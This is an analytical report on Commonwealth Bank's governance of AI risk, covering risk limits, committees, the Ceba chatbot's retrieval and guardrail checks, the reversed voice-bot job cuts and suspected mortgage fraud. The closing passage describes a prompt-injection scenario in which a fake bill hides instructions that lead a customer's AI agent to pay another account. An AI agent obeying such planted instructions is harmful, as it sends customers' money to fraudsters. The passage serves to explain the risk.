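They also show how to estimate severity in dollars. In their example, customers try two to five times a month to trick a chatbot into giving financial advice the firm isn't licensed to give. They put the chance of a resulting loss at 10 to 25 per cent per quarter, and the cost at $500,000 to $5 million. With better controls, the chance falls to between 1 and 3 per cent, and the cost to between $100,000 and $1 million.

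This method lets a board compare the result with fraud losses or system failures. But multiplying the low ends of these ranges, and then the high ends, gives an expected loss of $50,000 to $1.25 million a quarter before the controls are improved. A limit of $500,000 would fall inside that range, so the board could not tell whether the chatbot was within the limit. The estimates are more useful for comparing controls, since the highest figure after the improvements, $30,000, is below the lowest figure before them.

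### What others have published

Few firms seem to have published AI risk appetite statements that include numbers. One reason may be that many firms had not set a risk appetite for AI until recently. In a 2025 survey that the UTS Human Technology Institute commissioned, fewer than one in four of the 27 respondents from financial firms had included AI in their risk appetite statement. The sample is small and leans towards larger organisations, so it gives only a rough idea of the sector.

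A financial institution can publish its general appetite for risk, as the Reserve Bank of Australia does by including its risk appetite statement in its *Risk Management Policy* (2023). Its *AI Transparency Statement* commits it to approved tools, "clear guardrails", proportionate checks and human oversight. These conditions govern how staff may use AI, but they do not measure how often the tools go wrong or specify how many errors the Reserve Bank would accept.

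The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority covered risk appetite in a presentation on AI to chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises, according to RegAlert, a site that tracks regulatory news. For smaller organisations, AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* suggests that a simple guide may be enough for low-risk uses, and that higher-risk systems may need clearer thresholds.

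Banks have understandable reasons to keep their limits private. A published limit of 0.5 per cent could look like permission to give customers 1,000 unsupported answers a month, and details of what triggers an alarm could help attackers avoid it. But a bank could still publish its results without the limits. Commonwealth Bank already publishes its liquidity ratio, and it could also publish the share of Ceba's generated answers that fail a check, and the sample size.

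### When caution is also a risk

The limits described so far all set a maximum level of risk. Ranil Boteju, who became Commonwealth Bank's chief AI officer in 2026 after more than a decade in senior data and AI roles overseas, said in an interview on the bank's website that being overly cautious is a risk too (Commonwealth Bank, *Done right, AI is 'invisible'*, 2026). He said that "a risk appetite that enables us to test things" would be critical, and that the bank also had to protect customers' privacy and know that its tools gave correct results.

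One would expect Boteju to favour a generous risk appetite, since his job is to get AI adopted across the bank, but there are other reasons for one. The bank's formal definition of AI risk includes failing to deliver AI systems in time, and APRA warned in April that firms that do not embrace AI may fall behind. The Financial Stability Board adds that a bank without AI may be less able to detect fraud.

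Excessive caution can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute describe a hypothetical firm that chooses a conservative, less capable AI tool to avoid trouble with regulators. Its staff find the tool inadequate and use unapproved ones, which the firm's risk team cannot see. APRA found staff at some real firms using AI tools outside approved controls, though it drew a different lesson. It welcomed experimentation by staff, but found that firms had done little to match it to their risk appetite and often relied on written policies where they could have blocked risky uses technically.

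A board can accommodate both concerns by setting different limits for testing and live use. It might accept a 5 per cent error rate in a trial with made-up customer data, 1 per cent in a pilot where an employee checks every answer, and 0.5 per cent once customers receive the answers directly. These numbers are again illustrative. The stages should give tests room to fail while protecting customers from the failures, and somebody should have to approve each move to the next stage.

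The board would also need indicators of excessive caution, such as the time from proposal to decision for a low-risk AI project. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute suggest setting a minimum level of adoption for workplace AI tools, below which the firm reviews its investment. Commonwealth Bank reports that over 80 per cent of its employees use AI every week, but it has not said whether its board treats this as a risk indicator. The figure would be a poor indicator on its own, because an employee who uses AI to rewrite one email a week counts the same as one who uses it to stop fraud. The bank could therefore raise it easily without performing any better.

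## Who oversees AI risk at the bank, and how is an AI system approved?

Commonwealth Bank's board sets its appetite for AI risk, and committees of executives and managers oversee how the bank stays within it. An authorised person at a much lower level has to approve each AI model before launch. The AI Risk Committee advises on higher-risk uses, but the bank has not said that the committee can stop one.

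### From the board to the business units

According to Commonwealth Bank's *2026 Corporate Governance Statement* (2026), the board has delegated the running of the bank to the chief executive, Matt Comyn, except for matters it reserves for itself or its committees. Comyn has delegated some of these powers to other executives. The board still decides the risk appetite and approves the Group AI Policy. Commonwealth Bank also reports that the board monitored the bank's investments in priority uses of AI during the year, so the directors see at least some AI projects individually.

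The board's Risk & Compliance Committee does the more detailed work. It had seven members in June 2026, with Rob Whitfield as chair. Commonwealth Bank's *Risk & Compliance Committee Charter* (2025) requires all members to be independent non-executive directors. They review the risk appetite statement before the board approves it, compare the bank's actual risks with it and challenge management's proposals. They also approve the appointment or removal of the chief risk officer, and they can hire independent experts at the bank's expense. Such experts could be useful for AI, because directors who know a system only from its managers' description will struggle to challenge those managers.

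Commonwealth Bank lists seven focus areas for this committee in the 2026 financial year, including monitoring how the bank manages AI risks. The only other specific kind of risk on the list is financial crime. The directors were therefore giving AI particular attention in the same year that O'Malley, the board's chair, left it out of his list of areas to strengthen.

The committee meets at least six times a year, which is not often enough to follow a chatbot's performance closely. Between meetings, its chair can approve temporary changes to the risk appetite and indicator values in exceptional circumstances, but must report them at the next meeting. If a chatbot exceeded its error limit, the chair alone could in principle raise the limit for a few weeks. The bank has not disclosed whether the chair has ever done this for AI.

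The Executive Leadership Team, made up of Comyn and the bank's most senior executives, sits below the board. It has a Financial Risk Committee and a Non-Financial Risk Committee, and the business and support units have their own versions of both. Much of the routine oversight happens in the units. Commonwealth Bank said in August 2026 that each unit's non-financial risk committee oversees that unit's AI use cases, issues, incidents and controls. The bank uses "issue" to mean a weakness or gap in a control, such as a chatbot without a working shutdown switch, and "incident" to mean something that has happened, which could include a wrong answer to a customer.

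The bank also separates three roles, which it calls the Three Lines of Accountability. The people who run a business manage its risks, risk staff write the frameworks and set the boundaries, and auditors independently check how well the arrangement works. For each material risk type, a senior "Risk Steward" judges whether the framework is adequate. The bank has not named the steward for AI.

Commonwealth Bank advertised for someone at Bankwest, one of its brands, to assess new and materially changed AI uses, decide the risk tier of each and send it to the right committee. The same person would turn group policy into practical instructions for Bankwest's teams and check that the evidence for each control was complete. If they place a use in too low a tier, it may never reach the committee that would have questioned it. Other units may organise the work differently. The bank has not published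 its tiers or the criteria for them.

### The AI Risk Committee and the Model Risk Governance Committee

Two specialist committees deal with AI. According to Commonwealth Bank, the AI Risk Committee supervises the bank's framework for AI risk, gives "challenge and advice" on higher-risk uses, and advises on changes to the Group AI Policy. The Model Risk Governance Committee oversees the framework for all models, including AI models and those that estimate loan defaults, and supports their approval.

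If the bank wanted a chatbot to discuss repayment options with customers behind on their loans, the Model Risk Governance Committee would presumably ask whether the model was accurate enough and whether its developers had tested it on realistic conversations. The AI Risk Committee could ask whether a chatbot should have these conversations at all, and how quickly a distressed customer could reach a person.

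The Model Risk Governance Committee gets its authority from the executives' Financial Risk Committee. The bank doesn't state where the AI Risk Committee's authority comes from, although iTnews places it below executive level and above business unit management. The bank also doesn't explain who makes the decision if the AI Risk Committee advises against a use but the business unit wants to go ahead.

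The committee's advice can still influence executives without a veto. An executive who launched a system against the committee's written advice would find it hard to convince regulators that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm if the system then harmed customers. This deterrent depends on someone referring the system to the committee and the committee recording its advice.

Later publications have not settled the question of a veto or named the committee's members. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Director guide to AI governance*, published in June 2026, includes Commonwealth Bank as a case study but adds nothing about either. The committee chart in the bank's August 2026 governance statement omits the AI Risk Committee. The bank probably hasn't abolished it, because the chart also omits the Model Risk Governance Committee, and the bank lists both in its Pillar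 3 report of the same date.

Commonwealth Bank's *CBA FY24 Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosure* (2024) lists the Model Risk Governance Committee among the bank's key committees but not the AI Risk Committee, which was on the list a year later. The same report puts AI under operational risk, so the bank moved it to strategic risk afterwards. The bank probably set up the AI Risk Committee, or gave it a more important role, at around the same time.

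Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, describes a clearer approval process. In Commonwealth Bank's *How can companies build trust in AI?* (2026), Telstra executive Lisa Green explains that an AI Risk and Oversight Committee reviews all new models and systems, as well as significant changes to them. Higher-risk projects then go to a Data and AI Council and, where necessary, to senior executives for final approval. Telstra therefore relies less on an initial decision about which projects the committee should see, but the committee has far more to review. Commonwealth Bank's committee can concentrate on fewer cases, as long as the ones that need its review reach it.

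The bank has also not disclosed whether its chief AI officer, Ranil Boteju, sits on the AI Risk Committee or can approve models himself. If he did both, he would be helping to judge whether each use of AI was safe enough while also being responsible for expanding its use. When Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced his appointment, it emphasised that he had led a team of more than 2,000 people at Lloyds Banking Group in London and delivered over 50 generative AI projects.

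### How Ceba produces an answer

Ceba, the chatbot in the bank's app, is the best example for following an AI system through the controls because the bank describes in some detail how it works. Ceba can help customers with set tasks, such as activating a card, and can connect them to an employee. For certain questions, it can also use generative AI to write an answer from public information on the bank's website.

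Ceba uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a large language model relevant text to work from before it writes. Without RAG, the model would answer from patterns in its training text, which might include last year's fees or another bank's rules.

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to use a debit card overseas, and the website lists a fee of 3 per cent (an invented figure). The software first searches the website for relevant passages. The bank doesn't describe its search method, but systems of this kind often convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The software then sends the question and the chosen passages to the language model, which drafts an answer.

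The model can still get the answer wrong. It might give the fee as 2 per cent, or correctly give 3 per cent but invent an exemption for New Zealand. The bank therefore built what it calls a groundedness guardrail. This software receives the question, the retrieved passages and the draft answer, and checks whether the passages fully support the answer. It should flag both drafts, the second because the passages don't mention an exemption.

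Commonwealth Bank says this guardrail is one of several that check Ceba's responses before customers see them. It does not say what happens to a flagged answer. The software might discard it, have the model generate another, or offer to connect the customer to an employee. The bank also has not published how often the guardrail flags an answer or how accurate the guardrail is.

### What the guardrail can miss

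The guardrail only compares the answer with the retrieved text, so it cannot detect an out-of-date fee on the bank's website. An error rate measured against the bank's published information has the same limitation.

A search error can have the same effect. If the software retrieves the credit card page instead of the debit card page, the model may summarise it accurately and still give the customer the wrong fee. The guardrail also receives the question, so it might detect the mismatch, but the bank describes it as checking whether the text supports the answer, not whether the software found the right text.

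Answers can also mislead by leaving something out. The relevant page might give the 3 per cent fee in one paragraph and a separate charge for cash withdrawals in another. If the software retrieves only the first paragraph, an answer that mentions only the 3 per cent fee is fully supported by the retrieved text, but the customer may then withdraw cash abroad and pay more than they expected. A correct general answer may also be bad guidance for a particular customer, such as one who is about to miss a loan repayment and needs to speak to the hardship team.

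The guardrail will also make mistakes of its own. Suppose the model drafts 200,000 answers a month, 2 per cent of them with an unsupported claim. If the guardrail catches 90 per cent of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the good ones, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 unsupported drafts | 3,600 | 400 |
| 196,000 supported drafts | 5,880 | 190,120 |

More than six in ten flags would be false alarms, even though the guardrail classifies most drafts correctly, because good drafts are much more common than bad ones. If the bank made the check stricter, so that it caught 97 per cent of the bad drafts but also flagged 8 per cent of the good ones, it would miss only 120 unsupported answers but flag 15,680 good ones. If the software discarded every flagged draft, thousands more customers would have to ask again or wait for an employee. The choice between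 these settings is partly a question of risk appetite, so the developers shouldn't make it alone.

### From idea to launch

The bank has six principles that guide how its staff apply its rules to AI. Staff should consider environmental and social effects, including effects on human rights. An AI system's outputs should not unfairly discriminate, and people should be able to understand what the system does. The system should comply with privacy and data protection laws, and it should perform reliably for its intended purpose, with security in proportion to the risks. Under the last principle, accountability, people should oversee the system, and there should be a record of which employees are accountable for it.

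The bank drew on its code of conduct, Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the OECD's AI principles to write its AI principles. These are too general to work as tests on their own. For instance, "should not unfairly discriminate" does not specify how much worse a chatbot may perform for customers with limited English before the bank has to fix it. The detailed requirements come from existing policies, which the Group AI Policy framework matches to each stage of a system's life. By August 2026 the bank had added a Group Artificial Intelligence Standard, which brings these requirements together.

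A project begins with ideation, when staff define a problem and consider whether AI can help. A pre-screening process then identifies systems that may need enhanced oversight. If a system does need it, experts and senior leaders must review the system before development starts. The bank has not published the screening questions or disclosed whether Ceba's generated answers triggered these extra reviews, though a customer-facing use of generative AI seems an obvious candidate. Early review makes sense because a team can change its plans more easily before it has built anything.

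Staff also complete a preliminary model risk assessment, which determines how much governance the model needs throughout its life. The risk rating affects how thoroughly a reviewer examines the model and whether a technical committee helps approve it. As with the risk tiers at Bankwest, a mistake in this assessment could carry through to later stages.

During development, the team documents how it built the model so that others can check the work. The bank's toolkits recommend methods for explaining the results of AI that does not generate content. For generative AI, the bank requires a record of inputs and outputs. Such a record would show which question and passages led to a particular answer from Ceba, but not why the model produced those words.

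Developers must also check that their data are good and represent the people the model will affect. The toolkits help them compare error rates between groups of customers, but the bank does not say that every team must do this. Every AI System must comply with the bank's privacy obligations, and the bank has a process for assessing privacy risks. The bank must also tell customers when they are dealing with AI, including Ceba, except in rare cases such as work on fraud.

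The developers then test the model, and a colleague who did not develop it reviews it. The reviewer checks how well it performs, whether the data are relevant and complete, and whether they could be biased. Checking the data is harder for a large language model from an outside supplier, because the reviewer usually cannot inspect the training data. For a system like Ceba, the review would have to rely more on asking many realistic questions and checking the answers. It should also cover the search and the guardrails, since a good model can give a bad answer if the search returns the wrong page.

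The bank does not word all of these steps equally firmly. The table shows which ones it requires, which it expects and which may happen:

| Stage | Step | How the bank words it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Pre-screening | In place, with no exceptions mentioned |
| Ideation | Extra reviews by experts and senior leaders | Only if pre-screening identifies a need |
| Ideation | Preliminary model risk assessment | Part of the process, with no exceptions mentioned |
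| Development | Record of inputs and outputs for generative AI | Required |
| Development | Check of data quality and representativeness | Required |
| Development | Comparison of results between customer groups | Toolkits support it |
| Development | Compliance with privacy obligations | Required |
| Development | Telling customers that they are dealing with AI | Required, with rare exceptions |
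| Development | Shutdown or fall-back mechanism | May be among the safety measures |
| Development | Testing by the developers | Expected |
| Development | Independent review | Required |
| Deployment | Security testing, such as simulated attacks | May happen |
| Deployment | Approval by an authorised person | Required |
| Deployment | Oversight by a technical committee | May happen, depending on the risk rating |
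| Management | Ongoing monitoring | Expected |
| Management | Independent review and approval of updates | May be necessary, depending on the change |
| Management | Decommissioning | Follows once the model is unnecessary or replaced |

Summaries can easily lose these differences. Capital Brief's *CBA considers limiting customer use of external AI*, a news item on the February report, states that guardrails "must be implemented to prevent models going rogue", but in the supporting quotation the bank says only that safety measures "may include" a way to shut a model down or fall back on something else.

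It is reasonable to make some steps optional, since a model that sorts internal documents may not need the same simulated attacks as a chatbot that millions of people can use. But the bank does not say which features make security testing or a shutdown mechanism compulsory. It also introduces the whole process by saying requirements "may be applied" depending on the system and its use, so even the firmer items in the table may not cover every AI System.

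The final approval is equally hard to assess from outside, because the bank does not specify how senior the authorised person must be or whether they can belong to the team that wants to launch the model. The bank also does not name the technical committee. It is probably the Model Risk Governance Committee, at least for some models, because supporting approvals is part of that committee's job.

### After launch

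The bank expects staff to monitor AI models for as long as they are in use. It periodically reviews whether each model is still fit for its purpose, how well it performs and whether its controls are adequate. The bank does not say in its February report how often it reviews models in general, but it mentions "annual reviews" in the accompanying press release.

The clearest example of monitoring is the model that detects abusive messages in payments. In 2019 the bank found that more than 8,000 customers had received several transfers of under $1 with abusive descriptions during a three-month sample. It first introduced a filter for abusive words, then built an AI model that could recognise subtler and more sustained abuse. A specialist team reviews the cases the model finds and, with the recipient's consent, can send the abuser a warning letter or restrict their digital banking. The bank regularly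 retrains the model on cases the team has confirmed, and reviews it every year.

Having people check the model's findings protects customers from false accusations. It does less to reveal abuse that the model misses, because the model doesn't flag those messages for review. Retraining on confirmed cases could make the model better at recognising familiar abuse while it still misses new forms. The bank could reduce this problem by checking a sample of messages that the model did not flag and by adding cases that customers report. It has not said whether it does either.

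It is hard to decide what counts as a change to Ceba. The bank's February report says that an update to a model may need independent review and approval, depending on its type and importance. Its August 2026 Pillar 3 report is firmer, and lists independent validation before a model goes into use and after any material change among the bank's controls on model risk. But Ceba's answers can also change when nobody has touched the model. When an employee rewrites a web page about fees, Ceba's answers about those fees change too, possibly within minutes, and few people would think of that as updating an AI model. The team responsible for Ceba therefore needs to know about changes to the website, and ideally to run a set of test questions after each important one.

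The bank also has to keep track of which models are in use. The Bankwest advertisement refers to a Group Model Register for AI, so the bank has at least one central list. If several applications share one model, a register of models may not record how their users, instructions and risks can differ.

### When something goes wrong

The bank's risk framework requires staff to identify, record, assess and resolve incidents that involve an AI System through the same process as any other operational risk or compliance incident. Accountable individuals manage the incident and decide whether the bank needs to compensate customers or provide another remedy. By August 2026 the bank had added guidance specifically on AI issues and incidents.

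The bank also requires a root cause analysis of each incident, in which staff look for the reason behind the immediate error. In the example of the overseas card fee, a customer who received the wrong figure could have done so for at least four reasons:

- The website was out of date, so the people who maintain the page need to correct it.
- The software retrieved the wrong page, so the developers need to improve the search.
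- The language model ignored the right page and invented a figure, so they may need to change its instructions or replace the model.
- The guardrail should have flagged the answer but didn't, so they need to test and adjust the guardrail as well.

Several of these can be true at once. If the model invents a figure and the guardrail fails to catch it, fixing only the model leaves a faulty guardrail that could miss other errors.

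Ceba's software sends the retrieved passages to the model with the question, so if the required record of inputs and outputs is complete, it should include them. Investigators can then tell whether the search failed or the model invented the answer. They would also need to know which versions of the model and guardrail were running at the time. Asking Ceba the same question again is not a reliable substitute, because a language model may word its answer differently and the website may have changed. The same records would help the bank find other customers who received the wrong fee.

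All of this depends on someone noticing the error. A customer who relies on a wrong answer may not discover the mistake for months, or may never connect a fee with something a chatbot told them. Complaints will reveal only some of the errors, which is another reason to check samples of answers. The bank has not disclosed whether it counts a bad draft as an incident if the guardrail stops it. Recording every one would produce too many incidents to handle, but a sudden rise in flagged drafts could be an early warning that the model or the website has changed for the worse.

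Serious cases can go beyond the unit's own committee to the board's Risk & Compliance Committee, which reviews reports on material breakdowns of risk controls and monitors management's plans to fix them. Under its charter, the committee also looks for themes across the cases it receives. This could help with AI, because two units may use the same supplier's model and each treat a similar failure as a small local problem.

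## Which AI risks has the bank met in practice?

Two AI problems at Commonwealth Bank have made national news since 2025. The bank tried to replace 45 call centre workers with a voice bot and had to reverse the decision. It also suspects that people obtained about $1 billion of its home loans by fraud, possibly with AI-made documents. Nobody has shown publicly that one of the bank's own models malfunctioned in either case. The bank's published controls mostly concern how it builds, tests and approves models, so they aren't well suited to either problem.

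### How much AI the bank uses

Commonwealth Bank reported screening an average of 80 million events a day in the second half of 2025. It also reported that its detection systems process more than 20 million payments and send customers 40,355 in-app warnings a day, or roughly one for every 500 payments.

More than 21,500 employees have completed the bank's AI training, according to the 2026 Annual Review, but over 80 per cent of employees use AI each week. Even if that share covers only the roughly 37,000 staff in Australia, about 8,000 people use AI at work every week without having completed the training. The February report excludes employees' own use of AI, so the controls it describes help little in judging this risk.

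The bank expanded its use of AI in 2026. Commonwealth Bank's *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences* (2026) announced an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. The agent looks for new patterns of fraud in payments data and writes rules to intercept them. The bank also began rolling out CommBank Companion in phases, an in-app assistant that informs customers about their personal and business finances.

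Companion's answers are harder to check than Ceba's generated answers, which a guardrail can compare with public web pages. If a customer asks Companion whether they can afford a holiday, the bank has to make sure the assistant looked at the right accounts, added them up correctly and did not miss next week's mortgage payment.

The bank expects the gross benefits of its AI uses to double in the 2027 financial year and exceed its investment, according to Broker Daily's *Business lending surges as CBA steps up AI* (2026). This suggests the benefits had not yet covered the cost. Such estimates are easy to get wrong, as the bank had already found with its voice bot.

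### The voice bot and the 45 jobs

In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was answering some of its calls. It said the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

The workers' union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

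The bank reversed the job cuts in August, a few days before the next hearing. It told the technology magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The magazine's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank apologised to the 45 workers, who could keep their jobs, move to another role or still take redundancy. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

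The voice bot may have done what the bank said it would, even if staff ended up with more calls to answer. Suppose that staff answer 50,000 calls a week before the launch (an invented figure). If the bot then takes 2,000 calls a week but customers start making 54,000, staff have to answer 52,000. A manager who looked only at the bot's statistics would see a saving and miss the extra calls that a team leader would see in the queue. The union says the bank refused to be open about its call volumes, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

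The published controls might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had applied them broadly. An independent reviewer of the model would check whether the bot understood callers and answered them correctly, which has little to do with how many staff the bank needs. Pre-screening is more relevant, because the bank says teams should consider an AI system's effects on staff as well as customers. The AI Risk Committee could also have asked to see the call forecast. But the teams and the committee would both have had to treat the redundancies as part of the AI project, and managers could easily have seen them as an ordinary staffing decision.

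The bank says it consults staff through its established processes when AI changes their roles. Consultation gives staff a chance to object, but it doesn't require anyone to test the forecast behind the decision. A rule would have been more useful here, such as no redundancies until the number of calls reaching staff has stayed below an agreed level for three months. The bank said in August 2025 that it was reviewing its internal processes, but it mentioned neither the voice bot nor the review's findings in its February 2026 report.

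### About $1 billion of suspect home loans

The mortgage case began in February 2025, when the first whistleblower complaint reached the bank through SpeakUP, its internal reporting service, according to MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*. Information Age's *AI heist CBA calls police over 1b loan fraud* (2026) reports that two whistleblowers accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements. Both articles rely heavily on the Australian Financial Review (AFR), the newspaper that broke the story.

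By July 2025 the bank was reviewing its loan book. It stepped up the work after news of an alleged $150 million fraud against a competitor, National Australia Bank, by a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate. The AFR reported that New South Wales Police learned in October or November of problems in Commonwealth Bank's loans. The case became public in February 2026. Broker Daily says the bank reported itself to police and ASIC that month, by which time the police may have known about the case for several months.

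Less than two weeks after the first reports, the bank also reported two brokers and many accountants to the authorities, according to MPA's *CBA reports two mortgage brokers to police over suspected fraud*.

The $1 billion is the approximate value of the suspect loans, not the amount the bank has lost. It is about 0.16 per cent of the $611 billion in home loans the bank held in November 2025. A borrower who lied about their income may still make every repayment, and if they stop, the bank can sell the home. Information Age understood that the bank expected to recover a significant portion of the money.

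Police investigating the Penthouse Syndicate had charged 35 people by late November 2026, according to *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* (Tchetchenian, 2026). These charges are not evidence about Commonwealth Bank's loans, because early reports on the bank's case found no public link to the syndicate.

A wider investigation followed in August 2026. The Fintel Alliance, a partnership between banks and the financial crime regulator AUSTRAC, combined data from ten major banks and found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans (Martin, 2026, *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*). That is less than the amount reported for Commonwealth Bank alone, so the two figures probably measure different things. AUSTRAC reports in *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* that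 banks have ended some customer relationships as a result, and it urges every mortgage lender in the country to check its loans.

### Did the fraudsters use AI?

The bank seems to suspect that some of the documents were made with AI, but there is little public evidence. The AFR, citing people with detailed knowledge of the investigation, reported that some of the suspect applications were AI-generated. Much of the other coverage repeats the AFR's report. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud* attributes the suspicion to the bank itself.

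In a statement quoted by MPA, a bank spokesperson blamed "criminals who actively evolve their methods" and did not mention AI. Information Age wrote at about the same time that neither the bank nor the authorities had disclosed how AI might have been used.

Chief executive Matt Comyn did not settle the question at a parliamentary hearing in November 2026. The heads of two other large banks, ANZ and Westpac, had linked mortgage fraud to brokers. *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate* (Ell, 2026) reports that Comyn declined to single out brokers and said that "technology is increasingly playing a role" in cyber attacks, scams and fraud. He was describing a general trend, and said only that his own bank had "detected a pattern" in its case.

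The use of AI-made documents is plausible but unproven, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there were. Forging a payslip doesn't require AI. In the ten-bank investigation, Martin describes fake invoices, fake payslips and inflated incomes without mentioning AI. But AI makes forgery cheaper and lets one person produce hundreds of convincing documents with matching details.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who commented on the case for Information Age, thought AI-generated documents appeared to have been a primary mechanism. But he was more struck by how familiar the rest of the case looked, especially the reliance on someone inside the bank.

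### Would the bank's AI controls have stopped the fraud?

The bank's AI controls would probably not have stopped the fraud, because they apply to AI systems that the bank builds or buys, not to a forger's software. The bank's definition of AI risk doesn't cover a criminal's use of AI either. It concerns the bank's own failure to deliver AI systems responsibly or on time. The case belongs mainly under fraud and credit risk. The AI controls would matter if one of the bank's own models had read the payslips or scored the applications. In that case, the independent reviewer should have tested the model on convincing forgeries.

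O'Reilly suggests searching customers' documents for signs of AI, such as very uniform sentences or formatting that is slightly too clean. This could help with a letter from an accountant. It seems less promising for a payslip, because payslips have hardly any sentences and real payroll software also formats them neatly.

It may be better to look for connections between applications. *Mortgage fraud* (Rigby and Shackell, 2026), an article for the law firm MinterEllison, recommends analysing patterns across applications, brokers, the people who refer customers, and the bank's own approvals. The ten-bank investigation found the same brokers, accountants and law firms in case after case. A bank can notice these repeated names whether a person or an AI model made the documents.

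A fair comparison has to account for the number of applications, because brokers now arrange more than 80 per cent of new home loans in Australia. A broker with four suspicious applications out of 1,000 is much less worrying than one with four out of 20, although a simple count would rank them equally. Leo Gagic, the head of a brokers' association, made a similar point about the banks' testimony in November. He has an obvious interest in defending brokers, but he is right that the totals mean little on their own.

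The bank has also stopped taking referrals from clients who have not held a loan with it for at least six months. In November 2025 it tightened its rules on loans that brokers arrange for companies and trusts, though MPA could not establish whether the suspected fraud was the reason.

### Scams, cyber attacks and the bank's defences

Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages, imitate voices and find weaknesses in software. ASIC described the risk as "here now" in a letter warning boards about AI, which is quoted in Australian Broker's *ASIC sounds alarm as AI-driven mortgage fraud accelerates*. The bank's own AI systems are also a new target for attackers, which is why the bank says it assesses cyber risk while developing and operating them.

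The bank spent more than $1 billion in the 2026 financial year on protection against fraud, scams, cyber attacks and financial crime, up from more than $900 million the year before. Some of this pays for AI. The bank uses AI to fight phishing, in which criminals pretend to be the bank to obtain passwords. The AI generates web addresses that could pass for the bank's own, and staff check whether a site exists at each address and have any fake sites taken down. The bank also works with the company Apate.ai, whose bots keep scammers talking and collect information about their methods.

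In November 2026 the bank released CodeCheck, a free tool for businesses that write software with AI. It guides an AI coding agent through a search for security flaws. The bank's engineers first built it to defend the bank itself, according to *CBA fights fraud with new AI tool* (Ell, 2026).

The bank reports that customers' fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, but it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to AI. The bank says its detection methods and app warnings played a crucial role, but it doesn't compare customers who received the warnings with similar customers who did not. Losses might also have fallen because criminals moved to other targets, or because of defences that don't use AI.

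The bank gives more specific evidence for a model that scores online and phone purchases in which the customer doesn't present a card. It says that adding this score made its fraud alerts over 14 per cent more accurate on average, and reduced potential losses by about $29 million in 2025. The savings figure depends on the bank's estimate of what criminals would have taken if it had not stopped them.

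The scam losses that the bank prevented or recovered fell from $242 million in the 2023 financial year to $147 million in 2026. Scammers may have attempted less, or the bank may have stopped a smaller share of what they attempted. The bank's auditor did not check the figure.

The published controls fit these defensive systems much better than they fit the mortgage case, because the bank runs the systems itself and can test them before launch, monitor them and turn them off. The fraud agent needs particular care, because if a rule it wrote wrongly stopped one payment in every 10,000, the bank would block about 2,000 legitimate payments a day, including some rent payments. A person should test each new rule on past payments before it takes effect, at least until the agent has a long record of writing good rules.

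### The model that finds abusive messages

The model that finds abuse in payment descriptions is the bank's clearest example of AI doing what staff could not do alone. An abusive former partner whose number has been blocked can still send one cent with a threat in the description, and no team could read the descriptions on 20 million payments a day.

The bank built the model by combining machine learning and language models, and trained it on confirmed cases with the customers' identities removed. Its developers tested several versions, and people who had experienced domestic violence advised the bank on how to respond to the cases it found. The bank has published its research and made the model available to other banks.

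But the number of cases has dropped, and the bank hasn't explained why in its publications. In the February 2026 report, the bank said the model "continues to identify over 3,600 cases each year". In its 2026 Annual Review, it put the number at over 1,700 for the year to June 2026. The bank also blocked more than 265,000 transactions that year because of abusive language.

The lower count does not show whether the model has become better or worse. That depends on what share of the flagged cases were abuse and roughly how many cases the model missed, and neither publication includes these figures. The model's annual review should cover this well, and whoever carried out the latest one ought to have asked why the count was so much lower.

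### Dependence on suppliers

The bank relies on OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for much of its AI. MPA reports that the bank invested in Anthropic in March 2025, which would give it a financial interest in a supplier whose risks it has to assess.

The bank depends on AWS for much more than AI. In the 2026 financial year it finished moving its core banking platform, the system that runs customers' accounts, to the AWS cloud. The move covered 17 million customers and 28 million accounts, and the bank says it caused minimal disruption. A serious failure at AWS could now affect customers' accounts and some of the bank's AI at the same time, which would be a problem if staff were relying on one to cope with the loss of the other.

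The bank has reduced its dependence on any single model. According to Broker Daily, its GenAI Studio can bring more than 100 large language models into a controlled environment, so a team would have alternatives if its supplier raised prices or withdrew a model. Switching still takes work, because instructions that produce reliable answers from one model may not do so from another, and the team would have to repeat its tests. Many of the alternatives may also run on the same cloud.

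The bank's supplier checks and APRA's rules on outside providers cover this dependence reasonably well on paper. The bank says it improved its frameworks for service providers and business continuity during the 2026 financial year. It is harder to tell how long each important service could run without its supplier. The bank lists a fallback only as an optional safety measure for a model.

### Customers who bring their own AI

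Customers may soon ask an AI agent from another company to do their banking. Comyn wrote in his introduction to the February report that the bank may not be responsible for such agents, but may introduce limits or controls where it identifies a material risk.

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their login details and asks it to pay the household bills. One of the bills is a fake containing hidden instructions for AI agents to send the money to a different account, and the agent follows them. To the bank, this looks like a normal payment by someone who logged in with the correct password. A warning in the app may not help, because the agent might dismiss it before the customer sees it.

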